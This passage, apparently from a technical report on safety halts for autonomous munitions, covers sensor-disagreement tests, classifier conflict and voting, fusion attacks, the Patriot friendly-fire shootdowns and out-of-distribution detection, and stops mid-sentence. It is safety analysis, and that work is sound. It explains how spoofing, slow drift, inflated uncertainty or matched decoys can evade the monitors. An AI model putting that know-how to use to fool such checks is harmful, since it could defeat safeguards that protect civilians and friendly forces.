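If the designers had set the camera's standard deviation at 27.5 metres instead of 16, the combined standard deviation would rise to 30 metres, and the same gap would score only 9 and pass. Overstating a sensor's uncertainty therefore hides disagreement. It also makes false halts rarer, so a design team under pressure to reduce them may be tempted to set σ too high.

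The average score can reveal a wrong σ. With two axes and the right σ, it should be 2. If the designers use 30 metres when the true figure is 20, it falls to about 0.9. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls a filter whose scores are too low "pessimistic". *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that the NIS needs only the measurements, not the true position, so a munition could run this check in flight.

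The average must include the measurements that the filter discards. Many filters discard any measurement with a high score, and *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns that the usual interpretation of the average fails if the average includes only the remaining measurements. For example, if a filter discards every measurement that scores above 6, the remaining scores average about 1.7 even when σ is exactly right.

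A large σ is sometimes correct, perhaps because rain has blurred the picture, but it still weakens the test. A gap fails the test only if it is at least √13.8, or about 3.7, times σ, which is 74 metres when σ is 20 metres and 111 metres when σ is 30. If the commander cannot accept an undetected gap of more than 75 metres, the munition should halt whenever σ rises much above 20 metres, whatever the score. Airliners follow the same rule when navigation satellites are too badly placed to reveal a dangerous fault.

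An error that grows slowly can also go undetected. Each new measurement pulls the prediction towards it, so if an enemy shifts the measurements by a metre or two at a time, the prediction follows and the gap between them stays small.

### Conflict over what the target is

To detect a conflict over class, the monitor compares class scores instead of positions. Suppose the two classifiers give these scores for the same vehicle:

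| | Launcher | Lorry | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Radar | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

One simple measure of conflict is half the sum of the differences, which runs from 0 for identical scores to 1 for scores with no overlap. Here it is

(0.88 + 0.14 + 0.74) / 2 = 0.88

and a monitor that halts above, say, 0.5 would stop the attack.

If the weapon only looks at a combined score, it may miss the conflict entirely. A common recipe treats the two sources as independent, multiplies their scores for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the launcher this gives

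0.098 / (0.098 + 0.0015 + 0.0075) ≈ 0.92

which passes a threshold of 0.90, even though the radar classifier gave "bus" a score of 0.75. The camera's score was so extreme that it outweighed the radar's. As the combine harvester showed, extreme scores are no guarantee that a classifier is right.

With two sources, the monitor can detect a conflict but cannot identify which source is wrong. The scores would be the same whether the vehicle was a launcher that the radar had misread or a bus that the camera had misread. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that consistency over time may help. If both sensors have indicated a bus for a minute and one suddenly switches to "launcher", the switch is suspicious. But the weapon can halt without resolving the conflict, and it needs to identify the faulty sensor only if it is going to continue the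 engagement.

A third source makes a vote possible. Suppose each of three classifiers has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a bus for a launcher and a 5 per cent chance of failing to recognise a real launcher, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for attacking | Buses attacked | Launchers wrongly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |
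| All three agree | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Two-of-three voting reduces both errors. Requiring all three sensors to agree protects buses far better but produces about 20 times as many false halts. Either way, the vote helps only while most of the sensors are reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) studies "Byzantine" sensors, whose reports an attacker has altered. With three sensors, an attacker who controls two decides the result.

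### How early fusion hides a conflict

All these comparisons need a separate result from each sensor, which some designs don't produce. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the weapon combines their results. In early fusion, a program merges the sensor data first and runs a single detector on the merged data. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a typical case. The program matches each lidar point to its position in the camera image, adds the visual features found there to the point, and passes the enriched points to one detector. The detector outputs a single list of objects, so there are no separate camera and lidar results to compare.

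Possenti and colleagues note that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. Fusion may also give one sensor more weight than another. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, an attacker can sometimes alter the fused result by spoofing only the dominant sensor. A monitor that reads only the final score would not detect the disagreement between the sensors.

Designers merge data early because it tends to be more accurate. Cao and colleagues compared models on nuScenes using mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100. Late fusion scored 66.7, and four models that merge sensor data before producing final detections scored between 67.3 and 72.1. A designer who wants both the accuracy and the check can aim with the merged result and run a separate detector on each sensor for the monitor. This requires more computing power and adds weight,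 which is a real drawback in a cheap drone that flies only once.

### Testing the checks

Researchers have tried such checks on self-driving cars, for which large sets of recordings are public. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) delayed one sensor's data, so that genuine pictures and lidar scans showed different moments. Delaying the lidar by one frame cut one fused model's accuracy at detecting cars by up to 88.5 per cent. At ten frames a second, one frame is a tenth of a second, in which a munition diving at 100 metres per second covers 10 metres.

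To detect the attack, the researchers trained a program to convert pictures and lidar scans into a common format, so that it could measure how well they matched. It compared each of the last three pictures with each of the last three scans, giving nine similarity values. A second program learned what those values look like in normal driving and flagged unusual ones. The researchers trained this second program on half of the attack-free test data and tested it on the other half, with attacks inserted.

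The results depended on the type of delay. Shahriar and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attacked sample looks more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Type of delay | KITTI data set | nuScenes data set |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Even an AUC of 0.97 does not fix a detector's false-alarm rate, which also depends on the threshold. If the suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of normal samples would catch about 60 per cent of attacked samples at an AUC of 0.97, and about 25 per cent at 0.88. Even 1 per cent may be too many false alarms. At ten checks a second, a 20-second dive contains 200 checks, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87 per cent. The monitor would have to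 wait for several alarms in a row, which uses up part of the abort window.

Khan and Hasan tested the opposite problem, a false object that appears in both sensors at once. They inserted matching cars and pedestrians into the camera and lidar data of 400 KITTI scenes. The detector, PointPillars, accepted 85.5 per cent of them (88 per cent of the cars and 83 per cent of the pedestrians). They edited recordings rather than fooling physical sensors, so the figure assumes that an attacker can make the false objects line up in both. PointPillars was also designed for lidar, so the false lidar data may account for most of the result. Still, a monitor that looked only for disagreement would have found little, because the camera and lidar data matched.

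*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) describes a method for exposing hidden disagreement between sensors by making small changes to a drone's control commands. The changes are chosen to widen the difference between the readings expected from sound sensors and those expected under attack. The method worked in a simulation with false satellite and lidar data. However, the drone needs some sensors that the attacker cannot reach, and a munition in its final dive has little room for extra manoeuvres.

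### When the sensors agree and are wrong

The main objection to relying on disagreement is common-mode failure, in which one cause corrupts several sensors or checks at once, so they agree but are wrong. An enemy can cause this with a decoy built to fool several sensors, but it also happens without a decoy.

Shared training data is one reason two sensors can make the same mistake. Suppose an army trains its camera and radar classifiers on recordings from the same three exercises, none of which included a combine harvester. A harvester is large, metallic and hot, so both classifiers may label it a launcher with similar scores, which would make the conflict measure close to 0.

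A shared position source can also hide an error from the location test. The radar and the camera both measure where the target is relative to the munition, and the munition uses its own position to convert those measurements into map coordinates. If spoofing shifts the munition's calculated position by 500 metres, both sets of target coordinates are wrong by the same 500 metres, and the gap between them does not change. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) has the same weakness against false satellite signals. Adding more munitions doesn't help if spoofing shifts all their calculated positions by the same amount, because the distances between them still look right.

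Weather can degrade different sensors at the same time. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports the results of simulating faults in Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Rain on both the camera lens and the lidar led to an average of about 39 safety violations, while mist on both led to 0.2. Two sensors may therefore compensate for each other well in one kind of bad weather and badly in another, so testers would need to try each kind.

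The figures from Cao and colleagues give a rough idea of how far real sensors depart from independence. Across all distances, the camera detector missed 53.6 per cent of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed

0.536 × 0.398 ≈ 21 per cent

of the objects, but the actual figure was 31 per cent. Distance explains part of this, since far-off objects are hard for both sensors. But even within 10 metres, where independent misses would coincide for about 3 per cent of objects, both detectors missed 5.2 per cent. For pedestrians at all distances the figure was 37 per cent. If a weapon's authorised limits forbid civilians near the target, two sensors that both fail to detect a pedestrian will agree that the street is clear.

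Even a rare shared cause of error can greatly weaken the protection that voting provides. In the earlier example with three classifiers, suppose something makes all of them mistake a bus for a launcher in 1 per cent of encounters. Under the rule that all three must agree, the share of buses attacked would rise from about 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent, some 80 times as many. Adding a fourth classifier with the same weakness would barely reduce that share.

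Designers can reduce the problem by choosing sensors that work on different physical principles, although *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) cautions that this cannot entirely eliminate common causes. They can also train each classifier on different data, and check satellite navigation against terrain or inertial measurements. Disagreement between sensors is a good reason to halt. Even with these measures, agreement does not prove that a target is genuine, so it should not override another trigger, such as one for unfamiliar inputs.

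### The 1983 alarm and the 737 MAX

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Its satellites, which watched for the heat of rocket engines, had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. All five reports had this same cause, so the later ones added little evidence of an attack.

Ground radars had detected nothing, but this did not yet contradict the satellite reports, because missiles launched from America would still have been below the radars' horizon. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. An automatic check of the satellite reports against radar would have had to wait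 several minutes for a useful comparison, while a system built to act on the satellite reports alone would not have needed to wait.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two vanes on its nose that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when that angle seemed too high, but it used only one vane on any one flight, even though the other vane's reading was immediately available. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A faulty reading also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

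Boeing's revised 737 MAX software compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, it keeps MCAS from activating, and the pilots fly without it. The software only has to detect the disagreement, since two readings alone cannot establish which vane is wrong. The original aircraft was also supposed to warn pilots when the vanes disagreed, but the warning did not work on most of the fleet because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional cockpit display.

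## Friendly-fire shootdowns in which no alarm was raised

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly jets, killing all three people aboard. In both cases, the Patriot computer reported an incoming missile, the soldiers believed it, and no separate monitor stopped the launch. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

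Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer labels it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The label depends on the object's speed, trajectory, altitude and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*.

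In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies. In Iraq the coalition used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as friendly. A friendly jet with a broken transponder sends no reply, and neither does a missile, so IFF alone can't distinguish them.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor.

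### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The aircraft was at 17,938 feet and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the UK Board of Inquiry.

The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for that label were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The crew interrogated the track and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. The Board treated the launch as the crew's decision, and its published summary does not specify the firing mode.

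The battery's IFF could interrogate in Mode 4 but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and cockpit warnings did not cover every such failure. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any interrogation during the mission.

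The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also concluded that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

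US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder. Its investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Board found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, although early reports had blamed its route. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a claim that the jet had missed the zone reserved for friendly aircraft.

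### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar without hurting anyone, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, recorded that the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy's.

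Less is certain about the battery. Government Executive reported that its crew had left it in automatic mode to take cover, and that the radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. This account comes from the press rather than an inquiry, and it doesn't include the symbol on the screen, the state of the F-16's IFF, the battery's communications or the number of seconds available.

The pilot was reacting to the Patriot's radar, so withholding the battery's missiles would not have prevented this incident. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth as saying that other aircrews had already had to manoeuvre hard and call for help to make Patriot batteries break their lock. To protect both sides, a halt would also have needed to stop the radar from tracking the jet.

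### The F/A-18

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's account in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made everyone more confident in the others. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White.

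The published summary did not explain why the batteries mistook a jet for a much faster missile. Hawley says the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". Hawley infers that the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

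Hawley also gives a different account of the order to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone took a second look. When the missile track appeared, the officer in the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

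The standby rule was an improvised halt that worked while it was in force, but the command to lift it was also, in effect, the command to attack. Requiring a separate order to fire would have been safer, though it would have used up some of the few seconds available against a real missile.

In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a reporter who had travelled with the battalion, adds details from largely unnamed Army sources. He writes that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. The operators could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, which makes an exact timeline nearly impossible.

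These accounts do not establish whether the jet's IFF was working. If the track was a ghost, IFF could not have distinguished it from a real ballistic missile, because neither can reply.

Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the command centre because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command decided against disciplinary action, although its inquiry found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures.

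### Four signals that could have been halt triggers

| Signal | Did the data exist? | Did anything check it? | Would a halt have saved the aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile label at odds with the flight path | Yes, in the radar track | Not in time | The Tornado probably, the F/A-18 possibly |
| IFF replies missing across many aircraft | Partly, scattered among units | No sign of an automatic check | The Tornado, if missing Mode 1 codes counted |
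| False tracks where radars overlap | Yes, in earlier reports | No sign of an automatic check | The F/A-18 probably |
| Weak or lost contact with headquarters | Yes | The crew knew, but could still fire in self-defence | The Tornado |

A conflict between label and flight path is the most promising of these for ballistic missiles. Riggs says the Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, or roughly 1,000 metres per second, while a jet might fly at 250. In five seconds the missile would travel 5 kilometres and the jet 1.25, so a monitor could quickly tell them apart. However, it would have to measure the speed independently. If overlapping radars had created the track, its recorded speed might also have been false, and a monitor relying on it would have detected no conflict with the label.

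Riggs's sources describe a case where such a check seems to have worked. About 100 miles south of the battery that killed White, another battery's screen changed the second F/A-18's label from unknown object to ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they had more time because they were further back, so they waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived.

The Tornado was a harder case because it really was descending and the criteria were broad enough to fit it. A monitor using the same criteria would have raised no alarm. The Board wanted criteria based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. A rule that the track had to keep behaving like one of those missiles for several seconds might have excluded the Tornado, but any delay would have used up part of the one minute the crew had.

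Missing IFF replies are more informative when counted across many aircraft than when taken one at a time. If 90 per cent of friendly aircraft normally reply, silence is ten times as likely from a missile, which never replies, as from a friendly aircraft. If the reply rate falls to 40 per cent, silence is only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times as likely from a missile, so it is no longer good evidence of an enemy. A monitor could track the reply rate of aircraft in known friendly corridors and halt engagements when it dropped.

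Exercises before the war had already given grounds for such a trigger. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, too few aircraft were identified during exercises in the region, and transponders had jammed when too many stations interrogated them at once. The Defense Science Board called Mode 4's performance in the war very poor and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a problem seen in many training exercises.

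A count of other aircraft's Mode 4 replies would not have revealed the Tornado's fault, but a similar count for Mode 1 would have revealed the battery's missing codes, since without them it could not identify any aircraft in that mode. A rule against firing without the codes would have saved the Tornado, but it would also have kept the battery from firing until they arrived. A less disruptive remedy would have been to pool failed interrogations from other radars along the route, so that somebody could warn the pilot before he returned. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off.

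False tracks were also a known problem. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a Patriot battery in Jordan had encountered them before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers prepare to engage a "missile" until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down an F/A-18.

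A monitor could have used the radars' positions to mark where ghost tracks were likely and required other evidence there. Another Patriot radar would not have provided that evidence. The reports from the two batteries near Karbala matched, so the disagreement test would have found nothing. The test might have worked with a different type of sensor, such as a satellite that detects the heat of a launch. According to *Machine Failing*, ghost tracks played no part in the Tornado and F-16 incidents.

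Contact with headquarters is easy to monitor. A trigger for poor contact would have fired in the Tornado shootdown, because the battery was barely connected. It would not have fired in the F/A-18 shootdown, because that battery was in contact with its command centre, which confirmed the error. Losing contact can even help. Riggs reports that the day after the F/A-18 shootdown, the same battery had lost its link when 15 ballistic missiles appeared on its screen at once. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

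### Why crews believed the label

An engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where ambiguous tracks are much more common. When the Army first fielded Patriot, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot's apparent success against Scud missiles encouraged the Army to rely on the mode.

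Tests had shown that the Patriot system misclassified tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that developers had not fully fixed the problem and that operators' training had not included warnings about it. Hawley, drawing on a classified Army inquiry, describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". The UK Board likewise found that training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

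Missiles were too rare to justify trusting the label. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Another six went unengaged because of where they were likely to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. If only 1 per cent of sorties had flown with a silent transponder, there would have been about 410 such flights, compared with 15 missiles. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen.

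The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. *Machine Failing* doubts that experienced operators alone would have greatly reduced the risk, because poor IFF left them little time or information with which to overrule the computer. The crew that spared the second F/A-18 is evidence for the Board's view, but they had extra time and had heard about the Tornado shootdown. Hawley is more pessimistic about supervision in general. He argues that people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then intervening within a minute, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

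This is a strong argument for an automatic monitor, although one that halts too often will teach crews to ignore it as well.

### Flight 752, the Gettysburg and Kuwait

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 as it climbed away from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's civil aviation investigators said that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar with north. The resulting error of more than 100 degrees made the departing airliner seem to be approaching from another direction. The operator reported the target, got no response from the coordination centre and fired anyway. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that Iran had offered little evidence for this explanation.

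If the explanation is right, a simple trigger could have exposed the fault. With an error of 100 degrees, an aircraft 10 kilometres away appears

2 × 10 × sin 50° ≈ 15 kilometres

from its true position, and every other aircraft on the screen is rotated by the same angle. Comparing one known airliner with its published route would have revealed this. So would an independent compass. Without an outside reference, the radar picture was consistent with itself, much as a spoofed satellite position is.

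The operator's failure to reach the coordination centre should also have stopped the launch. Iran's investigators said that the rules forbade him to fire without permission when he could not make contact. He knew he had not made contact, but nothing in the launcher enforced the rule.

In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. One reconstruction in *Machine Failing* suggests that the ship's computer had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a Navy jet that was landing. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on a descending aircraft, which fitted their fear of an attack. *Machine Failing* argues that the system should at least have alerted the operator to the change. Another explanation is that the crew misread falling range figures as altitude.

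In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived, and another missile narrowly missed a second jet. The Navy's investigation concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and blamed the captain's poor situational awareness partly on a lack of training with the rest of the carrier group. An obvious trigger would be an apparent missile on the path that aircraft use to return to their own carrier, although an enemy who learned of this rule could send missiles down that path.

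American F-15Es were also reportedly lost to friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026. Reports of these losses alone cannot show whether a trigger would have worked, because that depends on what the operators saw and which checks their weapons ran.

### When holding fire kills

In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. A needless halt at that moment would have had the same result.

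Patriot did much better against missiles in 2003. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims that Patriot destroyed all nine missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and recorded no damage or deaths from ballistic missiles. Critics point out that the targets were easier. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who notes that Iraq fired slower missiles than the Scuds of 1991 and that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles.

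Hawley puts the friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent, counting both shootdowns among 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* gets 25 per cent by adding the F-16 incident, though no Patriot missile hit that aircraft. Both rates are alarming, but neither reflects the lives that the nine interceptions may have saved. If a monitor had wrongly held fire against one real missile in ten, about one of the nine would have got through on average, and it might have landed harmlessly or hit another barracks.

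False tracks can also make crews hesitate when the threat is real. After the war's first interception, one of the soldiers at the controls told Riggs that he had initially wondered whether the missile was real. The Army credited that interception with protecting 4,000 troops and 100 helicopters.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force imposed the broadest halt, barring the batteries from engaging, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

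## Out-of-distribution detection in target recognition

A trained classifier has no written criteria for investigators to check, unlike Patriot, whose criteria for an anti-radiation missile investigators found too broad after the Tornado shootdown. The classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it learned, so a combine harvester can score higher as a missile launcher than a real launcher does. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to catch inputs outside those classes. In tests on vehicles, it easily catches very strange inputs but is unreliable with unfamiliar vehicles that resemble the known ones.

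### A snow-covered tank and an unknown tractor

Suppose a munition's classifier knows tanks and launchers, and its training pictures contain no snow and no tractors.

A tractor is a new class of object to a classifier that wasn't trained on tractors. Researchers call this kind of change semantic shift. The classifier has no correct label for the tractor, so any label it gives is wrong.

A tank covered in snow is an example of covariate shift, in which a known class appears under new conditions. Hodge and colleagues define this as a change in p(x), the mix of inputs the system receives, while p(y|x), the correct label for a given input, stays the same. The classifier may still recognise the tank from its gun and outline.

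A sensor artefact is something the sensor adds to the picture, such as blur from a loose mounting. Hodge and colleagues list sensor faults among the causes of covariate shift, but a weapon should handle them differently because a fault can spoil every picture. The munition only has to ignore the tractor and keep searching, but if its camera produces badly blurred pictures, it should not attack anything.

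The tank in snow is a harder case, because stopping is a false halt if the classifier works in snow, and only tests in snow can show whether it does. If the operational design domain excludes snow, the munition has to halt either way. Some researchers argue that OOD detectors should look only for new classes, since a good classifier ought to cope with new conditions. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) reply in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, that classifiers this robust do not seem to exist yet.

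Researchers call an unfamiliar input "near" if it resembles the training data and "far" if it does not. For a target recognizer, an unknown type of tank would be near and a photograph of a mug would be far.

### Six ways to score an input

The simplest method, from 2016, uses the classifier's own scores, the ones that add up to 1. Engineers call the highest of them the maximum softmax probability, and the monitor flags the input if it is low. The energy score, from 2020, uses the raw outputs behind those scores, z₁ to z_K, without dividing by the total:

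energy = −ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

A familiar input should have low energy, and therefore a high value for the logarithm, which engineers call the log-sum-exp. Here are both scores for three invented inputs:

| Input | Raw outputs | Top softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a launcher | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 9.0 |
| Blurred picture of a launcher | 3, 2.5, 2 | 0.51 | 3.7 |
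| Unfamiliar tractor | 12, 1, 1 | 0.99997 | 12.0 |

Both methods would flag the blurred launcher and rate the tractor the safest of the three. The energy score does better with the combine harvester, whose log-sum-exp is 1.0, compared with 4.1 for the real launcher. But it cannot catch an unfamiliar object that strongly shows the features the classifier uses to tell launchers from other vehicles. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them because it learned only what separates the two.

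Other methods look at the features, the numbers that the network calculates just before its outputs. The Mahalanobis distance, which researchers applied to this problem in 2018, measures how far the features f lie from the nearest class average μ_c:

D² = smallest value over all classes of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features normally vary. If the features vary independently, the calculation is the same as for gaps between sensors. A gap of 3 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 scores 3² = 9, while a gap of 10 in a feature with a standard deviation of 5 scores (10 / 5)² = 4.

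The nearest-neighbour method compares the input with individual training examples instead of class averages. Rainey and colleagues describe a 2022 version that scales each set of features to length 1, then measures the distance to the k-th closest training example. Engineers might set the distance threshold so that 1 per cent of the training examples would exceed it. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that these comparisons can take a lot of computing resources when the training set is large. With 256 features per picture, 10,000 examples take up about 10 megabytes, but 10 million would take up about 10 gigabytes.

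An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately. The monitor flags an input when they disagree:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. If two networks both give "launcher" and "bus" 50 per cent each, the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0, because their predictions are equally ambiguous and identical. If one gives "launcher" 100 per cent and the other gives "bus" 100 per cent, it is 1 − 0 = 1. Li and colleagues object that this kind of score becomes less useful as training data increases, because the networks' predictions converge, even on inputs unlike any in that data.

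Measuring reconstruction error requires a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training pictures. The score is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the original picture and the rebuilt one. The method depends on the network rebuilding unfamiliar objects badly, but a network that is good at rebuilding vehicles may also rebuild a tractor well. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with networks that estimate how probable a picture is. Those that fitted the training data better were not consistently better at spotting unfamiliar pictures.

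### What a good AUROC can hide

Researchers usually compare OOD detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC in the delayed-lidar tests. In this setting, AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one, and guessing again gives 0.5. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how well a detector performs at the single threshold a munition uses in flight.

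The false-positive rate at 95 per cent (FPR95) measures a detector's performance at a single threshold. In the usual version, the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. For a weapon that halts on rejected inputs, this means that 5 per cent of familiar inputs cause false halts, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies missed. Other researchers set the threshold to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and measure the share of familiar inputs rejected by mistake. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) reports both versions.

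If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the two versions give the same result. An AUROC of 0.99 then corresponds to an FPR95 of 5 per cent, 0.90 to 43 per cent and 0.80 to 68 per cent. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would therefore let through more than two in five unfamiliar vehicles while rejecting one in 20 familiar ones.

A badly chosen threshold can do much worse than this. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, worked with ten vehicles from MSTAR, a collection from the 1990s of radar pictures of military vehicles. The pictures come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground at night and through cloud. Lee and Kim trained a network on five of the vehicles and treated the other five, including a T-72 tank and a D7 bulldozer, as unknown. They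 set the threshold for each class at the highest score in its training data. The Mahalanobis distance gave these results:

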